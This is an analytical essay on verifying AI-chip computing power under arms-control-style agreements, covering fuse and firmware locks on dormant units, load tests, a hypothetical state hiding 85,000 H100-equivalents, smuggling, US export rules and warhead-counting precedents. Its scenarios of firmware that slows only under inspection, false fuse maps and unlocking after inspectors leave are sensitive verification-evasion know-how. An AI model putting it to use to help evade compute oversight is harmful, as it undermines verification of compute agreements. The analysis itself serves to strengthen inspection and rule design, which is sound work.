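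The inspector also needs to know what each bit means. An AI chip's fuses can hold serial numbers, calibration values and fingerprints of cryptographic keys as well as the list of disabled units. Without the maker's map, a bit set to one might mean that a unit is off, that a unit is on, or it might be part of a serial number. A maker willing to make a false declaration could also supply a false map.

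An inspector could test part of the map between fuse bits and units by running several chips to see which units are on, then stripping the chips and comparing their fuses. Bits that consistently match whether a unit is on probably control it. This wouldn't expose an override bit that the maker had left unused on every chip in the sample. Tracing the circuits from the fuses might expose it, but bunniestudios warns that fuse blocks are so closely guarded that even chip designers can't see inside them. If a foundry put the same back door in every block, it would look normal.

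Firmware limits leave no mark on the die because the chip loads them only when it runs. Nvidia's H200, for example, has a mode called MIG that divides the chip among several users. *Dissecting How Die Scaling Breaks GPU Fine-grained Scheduling* examined a division into parts of 64 and 60 units, which leaves eight of the chip's 132 working units idle. Photographs of the die would look the same with MIG on or off.

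### Asking the chip, then making it work

The quickest check is to read the number of running units with ordinary software, although a count of 132 on an H100 doesn't show which 12 are off. Diagnostic tools can show more, but their readings always pass through circuits and firmware that the maker designed. bunniestudios points out that a malicious circuit could defeat a self-test by supplying the expected answers. If firmware supplies them instead, there is no extra circuit to see under a microscope.

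Running the chip gives better evidence, because a unit that is off can't do any work. To test an H200, the tester first launches groups of tasks that the hardware must keep within a single cluster and records which units run each group. This places 124 of the 132 units. The other eight never receive such groups, so the tester then runs them alongside units whose cluster is known. Units in the same cluster share a connection to the cache and slow each other down, so a slowdown shows which cluster each of the eight belongs to. The results agreed completely with Nvidia's nvdebug diagnostic tool on every card checked.

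Each cluster has 18 units, so a cluster with 16 running must have two off. Of the 28 H200s tested, 23 had six clusters with 16 units running and two with all 18 running. Another had a cluster with only 10 running. The test can't show whether the units that are off are faulty.

The inspector also needs to measure speed, since slowing the units can reduce a chip's computing power more than switching them off, as it does on the H20. This can be done by multiplying large matrices at several bit lengths while recording the clock speed. *Dissecting the NVIDIA Hopper Architecture through Microbenchmarking and Multiple Level Analysis* (2025) reports that such a test reached more than 95% of the theoretical peak on an A100. An RTX 4090 exceeded its official peak, probably because it was running above its rated clock speed.

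A poorly chosen test can make a chip look much slower than it is. *An Inquiry into Datacenter TCO for LLM Inference with FP8* (2025) found that small matrices in particular leave much of a chip's speed unused. An H100 also lowers its clock speed when it reaches its power limit. *Demystifying the Impact of Physical Non-Idealities on Kernel Performance* describes gains of up to 3% from moving less data around the chip, which left more power for the compute units. An inspector can correct for much of this, and errors of a few per cent would not make an H100 look like an H20.

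The host can interfere more seriously. *MT4G* (2025) describes a tool that maps the compute and memory layout of an Nvidia chip in 6 to 14 minutes and of an AMD chip in about one minute. The tool could not run one of its tests on AMD's MI300X because the researchers could access the chip only through a virtual machine, a simulated computer that limits what software can reach. An inspector should therefore insist on direct access to the hardware.

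A chip could behave differently under test even if the inspector had direct access to it. Nvidia's RTX 3060 limiter detected cryptocurrency mining and slowed only that, and firmware could presumably detect and slow an inspector's benchmark in the same way. A load test therefore shows that a chip can run at least as fast as it did during the test, but can't prove that it won't run faster later.

### When to look

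Even a perfect reading can't show which units will be enabled if the inspector takes the die before the fuses are set. An image of an RP2350 as it left the factory shows calibration and serial data in the first block of fuses and nothing in the later blocks, which the customer hasn't set yet. An AI die taken from the wafer could also have unset fuses, but someone with the fab's test machine could still power it up. If its units are on by default, this early test would show which ones work, and so measure the built capacity that a later load test would miss.

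Inspecting chips after the maker has written the fuses solves this problem, but the result covers only chips configured by then. Suppose a maker secretly gives one chip in ten a faster setting. Inspectors who test 30 finished chips at random have a 96% chance of including at least one fast chip (1 − 0.9^30). If only one chip in a hundred is fast, the chance falls to 26%. Both figures assume that the inspectors sample from everything the maker produces and can recognise a fast chip when they test it. If the maker configures every chip honestly until the inspectors leave and then changes the test program, the inspectors will miss the change however many chips they test.

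Security engineers call this the gap between time of check and time of use. It is widest for methods that destroy the sample, because the chip examined is never the one used afterward. Infrared imaging narrows the gap because an inspector can photograph an installed chip, but it shows only the fixed layout, not the setting. A load test does measure the setting and can be repeated on installed chips, but new firmware could make the result out of date the same day.

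### Huawei's Ascend 910B

A skilled teardown can identify who manufactured a die without the maker's help. US sanctions barred TSMC from making chips for the Chinese company Huawei, and observers generally believed that the Chinese manufacturer SMIC produced Huawei's Ascend 910B AI chip. Heise online's *Surprise* reports that TechInsights bought one of Huawei's accelerator cards in 2024 and ground down its processor. Bloomberg Law's *Huawei Technologies’ Latest AI Chips Were Produced by TSMC* (2024) cites people familiar with the unpublished report, who said TechInsights found that TSMC had made the die.

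The number of cores on the die had also been unclear. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, found technical documents listing between 20 and 25 active cores for different 910B models. The previous generation had 32 cores, and CSET could not tell whether the new die also had 32, with many lost to manufacturing faults, or whether Huawei had designed it with fewer.

Photographs of a die can show how many cores were built, but probably not which ones are enabled. Tom's Hardware's *Huawei's homegrown AI chip examined* reports that photographs appear to show 25 cores on a die of about 666 square millimetres, compared with 32 on 456 square millimetres in the earlier chip. A model with only 20 of those 25 cores active should look the same as one with all 25 active.

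To find the enabled number, TechInsights would have had to run the card before grinding down its processor, or read the fuses and work out their meaning. No public account says that it did either. CSET's formula shows how a load test could give the answer:

speed in trillions of operations per second = 8,704 × active cores × clock speed in gigahertz ÷ 1,000.

One model, the 910B3, has a documented speed of 313 trillion 16-bit operations per second, which implies 20 cores at 1.8 gigahertz. But Huawei's documents list its clock speed as 1.65 gigahertz, which would imply 21.8 cores. CSET concluded that the documents were wrong. An inspector with a working card could settle this in minutes by measuring the clock speed and counting the running cores. If 20 are running, a die with 25 cores has at most five more to switch on, which would raise its computing power by a quarter at the same clock speed.

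## How much computing power could a false declaration hide?

A die set as an H20 could run almost seven times as fast as that setting allows, so it has much more computing power in reserve than a Huawei 910B with five spare cores. The hypothetical case below uses the H20's figures to estimate what a state could gain by lying about the setting.

Suppose a state that makes its own AI chips has joined an agreement to limit computing power. Its best chip has the same die design and speed as the H100. The state declares 100,000 of these chips at the H20's settings, with 78 units enabled and each unit multiplying matrices at a quarter of the normal rate. Inspectors strip a few dies, which match the declared design, and run some finished chips, which perform like H20s. After the inspectors leave, the state loads a second signed firmware file, and every chip runs at the H100's speed.

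If the agreement counts chips by TPP, the declared total is:

100,000 × 2,368 ÷ 15,824 ≈ 15,000 H100-equivalents

The chips actually deliver 100,000, so the state has hidden about 85,000.

To see what that could train, multiply the hidden H100-equivalents by an H100's peak speed, by the share of the peak that a real training run achieves (its utilisation) and by the time in seconds. For 90 days at 40% utilisation:

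85,000 × 989 × 10^12 × 0.4 × 7,776,000 ≈ 2.6 × 10^26 operations

This assumes 16-bit arithmetic. The H100 is twice as fast with 8-bit numbers, so a developer who could train that way might get up to twice as many operations.

### Is that enough for a frontier model?

The hidden computing power would have been enough to train many of the models released in 2026, though not the largest. The biggest training run known to Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks computing power, is xAI's Grok 4, at about 5 × 10^26 operations. The hidden chips could do half of that in 90 days. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra took nearly 10^27 operations, according to New York Times figures that Parekh (2026) cites in *AI: AI Loops 101*. The hidden chips would need almost a year to match that.

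Other strong models needed much less. In December 2026 Anthropic said that most of the Claude models it had released that year used no more than 10^26 operations each, including the later stages of training. The hidden chips could do that in five weeks. On the forum LessWrong, backslashN (2026), in *backslashN's Shortform*, called the disclosure "really bad news" for agreements that rely on monitoring computing power. Another user replied that this depends on how much computing the dangerous capabilities need, and that Anthropic's strongest models probably took more. As an example, the user supposed that Fable 5.0, an earlier version of Anthropic's best public model, took 3 × 10^26 operations. All 100,000 chips, using both their declared and hidden capacity, could perform that many in 90 days.

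Developing a model takes more computing than the final training run alone. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) notes that most of OpenAI's research computing in 2024 went to experiments rather than final runs. It also estimates that five leading developers each used between 615,000 and 1.74 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025. A state with 85,000 could not keep pace with any of them. It could still train a strong model using methods others had already worked out, which may be all it wants if an agreement has stopped everyone else.

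The H100 dates from 2022, but 18 of the 20 most powerful publicly documented clusters in December 2025 still mainly used chips of its generation, according to Khan, Burga and colleagues (2025) in *Should the US Sell Hopper Chips to China?*

### Changing the assumptions

The case assumes that every chip can become a complete H100. The table relaxes that assumption but keeps the 100,000 chips, 90 days and 40% utilisation.

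| What the state can unlock | Hidden H100-equivalents | Hidden operations in 90 days |
|---|---|---|
| 132 units at full rate | 85,000 | 2.6 × 10^26 |
| Half of the 66 dormant units work; full rate | 69,000 | 2.1 × 10^26 |
| 132 units at full rate, with clocks 20% slower | 65,000 | 2.0 × 10^26 |
| Half of the dormant units work; clocks 20% slower | 52,000 | 1.6 × 10^26 |
| No dormant units work; the other 78 run at full rate | 44,000 | 1.4 × 10^26 |
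| 132 units on, but still at a quarter of the matrix rate | 10,000 | 3 × 10^25 |

The H20's matrix slowdown matters more than its dormant units. Even if all the dormant units were dead, the state could hide 44,000 H100-equivalents by restoring the matrix speed of the 78 units already known to be running. If it could switch on the dormant units but not restore matrix speed, it would hide only 10,000. An inspector with time to investigate only one of the two restrictions should therefore choose the matrix slowdown.

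A lock on the links alone would hide no TPP, because TPP does not account for link speed, but it could still hide useful capacity. Suppose 100,000 H100s with slow links reach only 30% utilisation on a large run, and removing the lock raises that to 40%. The chips would then perform an extra 8 × 10^25 operations in 90 days. These percentages are made up, and the real gain would depend on how much data the chips need to exchange.

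TPP also excludes memory, but a memory lock could be used to evade a separate memory limit, like the one in the draft treaty from Scher and colleagues. Anyone counting only the usable memory on the 80-gigabyte version of Nvidia's mining card, for example, would have missed nine-tenths of the total.

### What else has to match

The state also needs hardware around the die that can support the higher speed. Without it, unlocking the die gains much less computing power. But inspectors who see such hardware may ask why a chip declared as slow needs it.

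Memory is the state's smallest obstacle, because the H20 already has 96 gigabytes of HBM, more than the H100's 80. Counting the HBM stacks wouldn't help an inspector much, because the H20 apparently has six, the same number that Khan and colleagues give for the much faster H200.

An inspector might still ask why a state would put so much memory beside a slow die. At six stacks per chip, 100,000 chips need 600,000 stacks of HBM, and a state that is short of HBM would not normally use it on its weakest product. The state could answer, perhaps truthfully, that it designed the chip for running trained models, which often depends more on memory than on arithmetic. Khan and colleagues describe the H20 as highly competitive on price for some of this work.

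Inspecting the links inside each server would reveal little, since the H20's reported link speed is the same as the H100's. The network between servers is more revealing. In training, a chip that calculates a seventh as fast produces results to share about a seventh as often, so 100,000 genuine H20s could use a much cheaper network than 100,000 H100s. A network sized for H100s would be suspicious, but it wouldn't prove the declaration false, because the owner could say it was planning for faster chips later.

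Power use looks like the best clue. An H20 is rated at 400 watts and the fastest H100 at 700, so running all 100,000 chips at the higher limit would raise their demand from 40 megawatts to 70. The circuit boards would need parts that can deliver 700 watts per chip, and the cooling system would have to remove an extra 30 megawatts of heat. An inspector with a trustworthy meter on the site's power supply could hardly miss the increase, unless the state could attribute it to other equipment there.

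The state could avoid most of this increase by accepting slower chips. Nvidia's plug-in H100 card uses 350 watts and, on paper, is about four-fifths as fast as the flagship. A state that copied the card's settings would stay within the 400 watts it had declared and still hide about 65,000 H100-equivalents. The real figure would probably be somewhat lower, because a chip short of power slows down under heavy load. Normal power use therefore doesn't show that the chips are running at the declared speed.

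A state that controls the firmware would have little trouble with software, because the die is the same and programs written for the unlocked chip need little or no change. Keeping the secret from staff would be harder. Ordinary software shows how many units are running, so any engineer who logs in during the secret run could see 132 instead of the declared 78, unless the state also falsified that reading.

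### Easier ways to get chips

China is the obvious comparison, since US export controls have led it to spend years acquiring chips by other means. Those means have supplied far more than 85,000 H100-equivalents.

Smuggling alone had brought in about 660,000 by the end of 2025, according to Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026). The range is wide, from 290,000 to 1.6 million, because nobody knows what share of smuggling is detected. Epoch AI made one estimate from chips that went missing on their way to legitimate buyers (median 530,000) and another from the Chinese grey market (median 700,000). The two methods share some evidence, so their agreement is only moderately reassuring.

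Later figures also point to large-scale smuggling. *No Red Flags* (Nanos, Patel and Sherman, 2026) estimates that more than 1.5 gigawatts of restricted Nvidia chips have ended up in China. At the ratio of computing to power that Epoch AI estimates for OpenAI, that would be about 1.4 million H100-equivalents. Customs records support the general picture. Juniewicz's *Trade data consistent with $3B of chips smuggled to China via Malaysia* reports that China recorded $3.8 billion of servers arriving from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded sending only $0.6 billion.

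A single diversion scheme can be on the same scale as the whole hypothetical deception. US prosecutors accuse employees of the server maker Supermicro of diverting $2.5 billion worth of Nvidia chips, which Epoch AI estimates is equivalent to about 141,000 H100s. The prosecutors explicitly say that $510 million worth reached China, but Epoch AI reads the indictment as suggesting that at least half of all the chips did.

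Renting is simpler still, and it has mostly been legal for Chinese companies. In December 2025 Tencent agreed to pay a Japanese cloud provider $1.2 billion for access to 15,000 of Nvidia's B200 chips, according to the Carnegie Endowment (2026). Epoch AI seems to count a B200 as about 2.5 H100s, so the contract provides roughly 38,000 H100-equivalents, almost half of what the false declaration would hide. In *What's going on with Jensen Huang, Megaspeed, and export controls?*, Grunewald (2026) estimates that smuggled and rented chips together make up almost half of China's AI computing power. Grunewald also estimates that only about 40,000 H200s have entered mainland China under the new US licences.

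Undeclared production is harder. Making 85,000 H100-sized dies would take about 1,200 wafers, little more than a day's capacity for a fab that starts 30,000 a month. But the chips would also need packaging, testing and, at five stacks each, 425,000 stacks of HBM. China already struggles to make enough AI chips openly. Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* puts Huawei's 2026 output at less than 4% of Nvidia's by computing power, and projects that the share could fall to about 1% by 2028 without foreign memory.

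A state in China's current position has little reason to build a programme around false chip settings, because it can smuggle or rent chips instead. A smuggled H100 works at full speed on arrival, and selling one isn't illegal inside China. A rented chip comes with its own power and cooling. Neither smuggling nor renting requires a lock that the state can lift at will and that inspectors can't detect.

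Cost is a weaker argument against unlocking than difficulty, because an H20 that could be turned into an H100 would be a bargain. An H20 costs about $12,000, while two smuggling deals in Epoch AI's list work out at around $50,000 per H100, although those prices probably include the servers.

China has had plenty of H20s to try unlocking. Epoch AI says China imported almost $18 billion worth, equal in computing power to about 220,000 H100s, which implies nearly 1.5 million chips. Unlocking all of them would add about 1.25 million H100-equivalents, almost twice the median estimate for smuggling. Chinese buyers still kept paying smugglers' prices, which is some evidence that they had no practical way to unlock the H20. The evidence is not strong, because a small group might have kept a method secret, or someone might have found one since.

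### If the easier routes close

The comparison with smuggling and renting assumes that both routes stay open, but they were already narrowing in late 2026. Nvidia has reportedly told its manufacturing partners to stop sending AI servers to four Southeast Asian countries, according to Nanos and colleagues. In November the US government began requiring licences for advanced chips in overseas data centres that supply significant computing power to Chinese companies. Downing (2026) reports in *Nvidia cracks down on overseas cloud AI GPU rentals for China* that Nvidia's cloud partners face a 51% non-Chinese quota and that black-market prices for a rack of B300s have risen to $2.8 million.

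Under a strict agreement, inspectors would record each chip from the fab to the data centre, so a smuggled chip would leave a gap in someone's records. Foreign cloud companies would have to report what they rented out, and a secret production line would need its own supply of memory. A chip with a false setting avoids all these checks, because it stays where the state said it would be, the number of chips is correct, and the state can buy the memory and build the data centre openly. Better chip counting therefore makes it more attractive to lie about what each chip can do.

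This reply is persuasive, but a strict agreement would also make the hidden capacity harder to use. Even at their declared rating, the 100,000 chips exceed the draft treaty's computing limit for an unmonitored cluster by a factor of over 900, so the state would have to conduct its secret training run in a building that inspectors visit. Splitting the chips into small unmonitored clusters wouldn't help much, because the draft's memory limit allows at most 13 H20s in each. Even unlocked, those would have the computing power of only 13 H100s, which is below the computing limit.

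A state might therefore keep the lock on, pass every inspection and wait until it was ready to abandon the agreement. Unlocking the chips would then raise its capacity from 15,000 to 100,000 H100-equivalents without any new chips, provided it had the power and cooling ready. If other countries noticed immediately, they would have about a month to respond before the chips had performed 10^26 operations.

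## Should rules count what a die could do or what it is set to do?

A state that declares 100,000 unlockable chips as H20s can hide 85,000 H100-equivalents only if the agreement counts each chip at its declared setting. If the agreement instead counted each chip at the top speed of its die, the same chips would use up about 109,000 H100-equivalents of the state's allowance as soon as it declared them (100,000 × 17,260 ÷ 15,824). Unlocking them later would add no uncounted capacity. But an honest maker of H20s would use up just as much of its allowance for chips that run at about a seventh of that speed.

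### The case for counting what was built

Built capacity is attractive mainly because an inspector can check it from a few stripped dies, without finding a fuse, trusting the firmware or returning later to see whether the setting has changed. Any error makes the count too high, which is the safer mistake for a limit on computing power.

Counting faulty units overstates the number of working ones only slightly. If each defect ruins one unit, a count of all 144 units on an H100-sized die is about 0.6% too high at 0.1 defects per square centimetre, and about 6% too high at 1 defect per square centimetre.

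This rule mostly penalizes makers who disable working units, which somebody might switch back on. The complaint that it punishes makers for salvaging damaged dies is therefore weaker than it sounds, at least for a country's total.

A maker can also avoid the penalty by designing a smaller die. If a second design cost $100 million, that would be less than 1% of the $12 billion in revenue once forecast for Nvidia's export-compliant chips. A product that sells in small numbers could not bring in enough money to cover that cost.

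A more serious objection is that the rule removes any reason to make weak chips from a large die. If a die counts the same against the cap at any speed, a state near its cap will run every die as fast as it can. The total stays under the cap, but customers who need little computing lose their cheap products, and more of the chips in circulation are fast.

An agreement's other limits also affect how much the choice matters. In the draft treaty by Scher and colleagues, counting built TPP would cut the number of H20s allowed in an unmonitored cluster from 106 to 14, but the memory limit already caps the number at 13. The memory limit therefore restricts H20s about as tightly as a built-capacity rule would, though it would do little to restrict a variant that shipped with much less memory.

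### The case for counting what is switched on

Enabled capacity is the computing power a chip's owner can use. Makers already publish the figure, and an inspector with a working chip can check it in minutes. Counting enabled capacity lets a company sell a partly faulty die for its actual value, and lets a gamer or an engineering firm buy a slowed-down card without being treated like the owner of a data centre. It would also let states reduce their computing power by permanently slowing their chips instead of destroying them.

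There is also a commercial argument against counting what a die could do, since a rule that counted every H20 as an H100 would cover more products than one that counted it as an H20. The Semiconductor Industry Association (2024), which represents nearly all of the US chip industry by revenue, told the US government that controls on lower-performance chips can backfire by giving a foreign competitor a larger market, which justifies more investment in catching up. It also warned that buyers were avoiding American parts for fear of rules they could not fully understand. The association has an obvious interest in selling more chips, but the mechanism is plausible.

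A rule that counts what a die is set to do would give an H20 a count that is too low by a factor of about seven if a customer broke the lock or the maker lifted it.

### What American rules say about switched-off units

The first US limits applied different tests to a chip's link speed and its arithmetic speed. The Bureau of Industry and Security (2022) covered chips that "have or are programmable to have" a total link speed of 600 gigabytes per second or more, provided that their arithmetic was also fast enough. Setting the link to a lower speed therefore did not exempt a chip that could be programmed to reach the threshold. The rule did not specify whether programming by the maker counted. The bureau's *FAQs for Interim Final Rule* (2023), its answers to exporters' questions, did not explain the phrase either.

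The 2022 rule had no such clause for arithmetic. It began with the theoretical maximum rate "when all processing elements are operating simultaneously", which could be read to include elements the maker had switched off. But the rate was then assumed to be the highest the maker claimed in its manual or brochure.

In 2023 the Bureau of Industry and Security removed the link-speed test from the rule, along with the word "programmable". The later text, given in full in the Bureau's *Implementation of Additional Due Diligence Measures for Advanced Computing Integrated Circuits* (2025), also omits the phrase about all processing elements. It still requires the theoretical maximum and still treats that as the highest figure the maker claims.

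The text doesn't cover disabled units, whether or not they are permanently disabled. The most natural reading is that they don't count towards TPP, because no maker advertises the speed of units its customers can't use. Events support this reading. Nvidia sold the H20 openly based on its enabled TPP, and when the government tightened its limits in 2025, it added one on memory bandwidth instead of counting the disabled units.

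The paperwork supports the same conclusion. For some chips below the top tier, an exporter could notify the Bureau of Industry and Security and wait up to 25 days instead of applying for a licence. The Bureau's *Frequently Asked Questions (FAQs) for "Export Controls on Semiconductor Manufacturing Items"* (2023) list nine things the notification must contain, including TPP, performance density and a data sheet. The list does not include whether the die has more units than the product uses, or how the maker turned off the extra ones.

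A blown fuse and a firmware lock therefore have the same effect on a chip's legal rating. This is odd, because the 2022 wording on links was at least meant to separate removable limits from permanent ones.

In comments that the Bureau of Industry and Security published with the 2023 rule, an exporter pointed out a similar problem with whole computers. A Chinese computer below the legal threshold for a supercomputer could be "quietly upgraded" after the sale. The Bureau replied that exporters should evaluate the information that reaches them in the normal course of business, and it promised to name more of the organisations involved, but it offered no way to detect the upgrade.

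### The density paradox

The Bureau of Industry and Security added performance density (TPP divided by die area) in 2023 to stop buyers from replacing one forbidden chip with several smaller ones that together matched it. A small, fast die has a high density, so it is controlled at a lower TPP than a large die.

An exporter asked whether to leave out the part of a die that holds on-chip memory. The Bureau of Industry and Security answered in its FAQs that the area of the whole inseparable logic die counts, but that stacked memory beside the die does not. The answer doesn't mention disabled compute units, but they are plainly part of the whole die.

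For a data-centre chip, the rule has two tiers:

- The upper tier covers any chip with a TPP of at least 4,800, and any with a TPP of at least 1,600 and a density of at least 5.92.
- The lower tier covers a TPP from 2,400 up to 4,800 with a density from 1.6 up to 5.92. It also covers a TPP of at least 1,600 with a density from 3.2 up to 5.92.

Together these give a limit that rises with the size of the die.

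| Area of logic die, square millimetres | TPP at which a data-centre chip comes under control |
|---|---|
| 500 or less | 1,600 |
| 600 | 1,920 |
| 740 | 2,368 |
| 750 to 1,500 | 2,400 |
| 2,000 | 3,200 |
| 3,000 or more | 4,800 |

The H20, with a TPP of 2,368 and a density of 2.9, escaped both tiers. Now suppose that Nvidia had built a smaller die with the same speed:

2,368 ÷ 3.2 = 740

The lower tier would have covered the chip if its die had measured 740 square millimetres or less. At 400 or less (2,368 ÷ 5.92), the chip would have fallen into the upper tier with the H100.

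The H20's die measures 814 square millimetres and could shrink by only 74 before the chip crossed the line. Leaving out the 66 dormant units would have shrunk it by that much if each unit takes up at least 1.12 square millimetres. At that size, all 144 units would fill about a fifth of the die, and they very likely fill more than that on a chip built for computing. So removing the dormant units would probably have made the chip illegal to sell freely, even though it would also have ensured that nobody could ever switch them back on.

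The paradox arises because the formula divides enabled speed by built area. The formula would have covered the H20 if it had used built figures for both or enabled figures for both. Dividing built speed by built area gives 17,260 ÷ 814, or about 21. The enabled area is probably smaller than 740, so dividing the enabled speed of 2,368 by it would give more than 3.2.

The mixture is defensible if the dead silicon stays dead. The density test is meant to make it expensive to assemble computing power from weaker chips, and dead silicon adds to the expense. A buyer who wants an H100's worth of computing from H20s has to pay for nearly seven large dies. But if the buyer can revive the dead silicon, the extra area is a purchase of future computing power, and the rule has treated the chip more leniently because of it.

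The Semiconductor Industry Association objected to the density test for a different reason. It argued that the government had already accepted chips with a TPP below 4,800 as less powerful, so high density was no security reason to deny them the simpler notification procedure. This argument overlooks the problem the test was meant to address, which was that buyers could buy many small chips.

### Trusted designers and everyone else

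A fab often has to rely on its customer to say what a die will become. In January 2025, after the discovery that TSMC had made Huawei's Ascend 910B dies, the Bureau changed what fabs had to assume.

Under the 2025 rule, when a fab or packaging company exports an advanced logic chip, it must presume that the chip belongs in the upper tier and is meant for data centres. One way to overcome the presumption is to show that the finished package has fewer than 30 billion transistors. For packages without high-bandwidth memory, the limit rises to 35 billion in 2027 and 40 billion from 2029. The fab, or a packaging company that the Bureau has approved, must vouch for the transistor count.

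The company can estimate the transistor count by multiplying the die's area by the number of transistors the process can fit into a square millimetre. The Bureau of Industry and Security admits that the result may be far above the true number. In a close case, the company can run software on the layout file to count the transistors, "both active and passive". Neither method accounts for fuses or firmware, so the GH100, with 80 billion transistors, fails the transistor test by a wide margin whether its maker intends to enable 132 units, 78 or none.

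Built-capacity rules like this one can be blunt. Apple's M1 Max, a laptop processor, has 57 billion transistors, so by transistor count alone a fab would have to treat it as a data-centre AI chip.

Apple avoids the presumption by the other route. If a chip's designer is on the Bureau's approved list, the designer's data sheet or signed statement of TPP and density is enough to overcome the presumption. The rule also accepted designers based in Taiwan and certain friendly countries if they had no Chinese parent and agreed to give the fab information to pass to the Bureau. Since April 2026, these designers must also have applied for approval, and their interim status lapses 180 days after they apply. A fab may not rely on assurances from the end user.

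So a chip's settings count only if its designer is trusted. This is sensible for an export regulator, who then relies on a lock only when the company that could lift it has a lot to lose by lying. The 2023 rule included a gentler version, a warning to fabs that a product with more than 50 billion transistors and high-bandwidth memory probably needed a licence.

The newest rule, the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026), goes back to enabled capacity but adds a test. The government reviews applications to export a chip to China and Macau case by case if the chip's TPP is below 21,000 and its memory bandwidth is below 6,500 gigabytes per second. It presumes denial for chips above those limits. The rule names Nvidia's H200 and AMD's MI325X as examples of chips that qualify for case-by-case review.

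Before each shipment, an independent American laboratory must choose and test a sample to confirm the TPP, memory bandwidth, link speed and memory capacity stated in the application. The exporter must also explain any change to the model's specifications since its launch. The test is better evidence than a brochure, but it measures only how the chip is set on the day of the test.

Whether the rules count built or enabled capacity no longer affects the GH100 die's eligibility for these licences, because even with all 144 units at full speed its TPP would be about 17,260, below the limit of 21,000. The choice still matters for newer chips whose TPP at full speed is above 21,000, because a maker could bring them under the limit by switching units off or slowing them down.

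Another condition, however, makes a special Chinese version unattractive. Shipments of a product to China and Macau may not exceed half the number shipped to customers in the United States, so Nvidia could not ship a chip there that it did not also sell in the United States.

| US rule | What it counts | Built or enabled capacity? |
|---|---|---|
| 2022, link speed | The speed a chip has or is programmable to have | Enabled, plus whatever programming can restore |
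| 2022 and 2023, arithmetic | The maker's highest claim | Enabled |
| 2023, performance density | Claimed speed divided by whole logic die area | Enabled divided by built |
| 2025, untrusted designer | Estimated transistors in the package | Built |
| 2025, trusted designer | The designer's stated TPP and density | Enabled divided by built |
| 2026, licensed sales | TPP and memory bandwidth, with laboratory tests | Enabled on the day of the test |

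### Encryption that a key switches on

Export rules for encryption have dealt with dormant features for years, and they do so more carefully than the chip rules. The United States shares these rules with the other members of the Wassenaar Arrangement, a group of countries that coordinate their export controls.

Export controls cover a product with strong encryption if the encryption is usable, has been activated, or could be activated by any means other than a secure activation mechanism. The maker must have built that mechanism into the product, and it must work for only one device or one customer, as a licence key tied to a serial number does. If the mechanism qualifies, the product can be exported with its encryption inactive as though it had no strong encryption, but the key is controlled.

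For AI chips, this would mean that a dormant unit doesn't count if the lock is good enough, and that exporting the means to unlock it requires a licence. A chip that owners could unlock with a BIOS setting, like the Phenom II, would count at its built capacity from the start.

Many firmware locks would fail the test. The driver that Nvidia released by mistake in 2021 worked on any RTX 3060, because a single signed file served every card. The lock was not tied to one device or customer, so the cards would never have qualified as limited under the encryption rules' logic. To pass, Nvidia would need a separate code for each chip or buyer, so that one leaked file could not unlock every card.

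Existing law may already cover some unlocking files. In 2023 the Bureau of Industry and Security said that even inserting a card in a slot could count as developing or producing a controlled computer, if doing so took the machine over the threshold. By the same reasoning, loading a file that turned an H20 into an H100 might count as producing a controlled chip. This is an extrapolation, and a court or the Bureau might disagree.

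Buyers may also resist chips that somebody else can lock and unlock. When the Bureau asked in 2023 about technical features that could exempt a chip from control, the Semiconductor Industry Association warned that customers would fear surveillance by the US government and buy elsewhere. It added that the industry ships over a trillion semiconductors a year and was very unlikely to be able to track them with such features. The risk of losing customers is serious, but the difficulty of tracking matters less because AI chips number in the millions.

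The encryption model works only because a government can punish the company that issues the key. When a state's own companies hold the keys, the state doesn't need an export licence to unlock its own chips.

### Counting warheads

Nuclear arms control is a closer precedent for that case, because the parties are states that expect each other to cheat. A missile that can carry ten warheads may be loaded with only three, and satellite images can't show how many are inside.

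The SALT II treaty of 1979, which never entered into force, dealt with this by counting missiles by type. If either side had flight-tested a missile with several independently targeted warheads, every missile of that type counted as having them. At two Soviet missile fields, Derazhnya and Pervomaysk, launchers for multiple-warhead missiles looked much like launchers for an older type without them, so the two sides agreed to count all the launchers there as multiple-warhead launchers.

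START I, signed in 1991, attributed a fixed number of warheads to each type of missile, such as ten for the Soviet SS-18 and three for the American Minuteman III. Each missile counted as that many toward the treaty's limit, even if it carried fewer, and inspectors could check that it didn't carry more.

The attributed number was negotiated, so it could also be too low. An American bomber equipped to carry up to 20 nuclear cruise missiles generally counted as ten warheads. Negotiators could likewise assign a die design a number between those for its slowest and fastest settings.

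START I also allowed a country to lower the number of warheads counted for a missile, but each side could claim a total reduction of no more than 1,250 warheads this way. If a country took more than two warheads off a missile, it had to destroy the platform that held them and fit a new one. Removing the warheads alone was too easy to reverse, much like a firmware limit, whereas destroying the platform was more like leaving compute units out of a chip's layout.

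New START, which entered into force in 2011 and expired in February 2026, moved to something like enabled capacity by counting the warheads actually on each deployed missile. Inspectors arrived at short notice, chose a missile and counted the covered objects on its front end. This counting rule was fairer to a country that loaded its missiles lightly, but it left both sides able to add warheads later.

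That risk was tolerable partly because adding warheads to a whole missile force takes months or years, and the other side has a fair chance of noticing. By contrast, a state could send new firmware to 100,000 chips in a day.

### Russia's complaint

New START also produced a long dispute about whether a conversion was permanent. The treaty allowed each side 800 launchers and heavy bombers, including those not deployed. A side could remove one from the count by destroying it, or by converting it so that a launcher could no longer launch a ballistic missile or a bomber could no longer carry nuclear weapons.

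The United States converted 41 B-52H bombers and 56 missile tubes, four on each of 14 submarines. The Navy reportedly removed the gas generators that push a missile out of its tube and bolted the hatches shut. The submarines and bombers remained in service, the bombers with conventional weapons.

When the limits took effect in February 2018, Russia's foreign ministry said it could not confirm that the converted tubes and bombers were incapable of nuclear use. American officials replied that the conversions complied with the treaty, which did not require them to be irreversible. The United States had declared exactly 800, the treaty's limit, so counting the 97 disputed tubes and bombers would have put it about 12% over. The two governments never fully settled the matter, and Russia was still complaining about the conversions when it suspended its participation in the treaty in 2023.

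The dispute didn't require either side to be lying. The Americans could have disabled every tube as they described, and the Russians could still have doubted that the tubes would stay disabled. A chip with 66 units fused off could lead to the same dispute, but inspectors can't look at a fused-off unit the way they can look at a bolted hatch. Negotiators would therefore need to agree in advance on what a maker must do to a die for it to count for less, and on what inspectors may see while the maker does it.

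### Choosing a rule

Rules can reasonably count enabled capacity for exports by companies that a government can punish, provided they specify what kind of lock qualifies. The encryption rules offer usable wording. The density formula should also stop giving credit for dormant silicon, either by excluding its area or by using the chip's built speed along with its full area.

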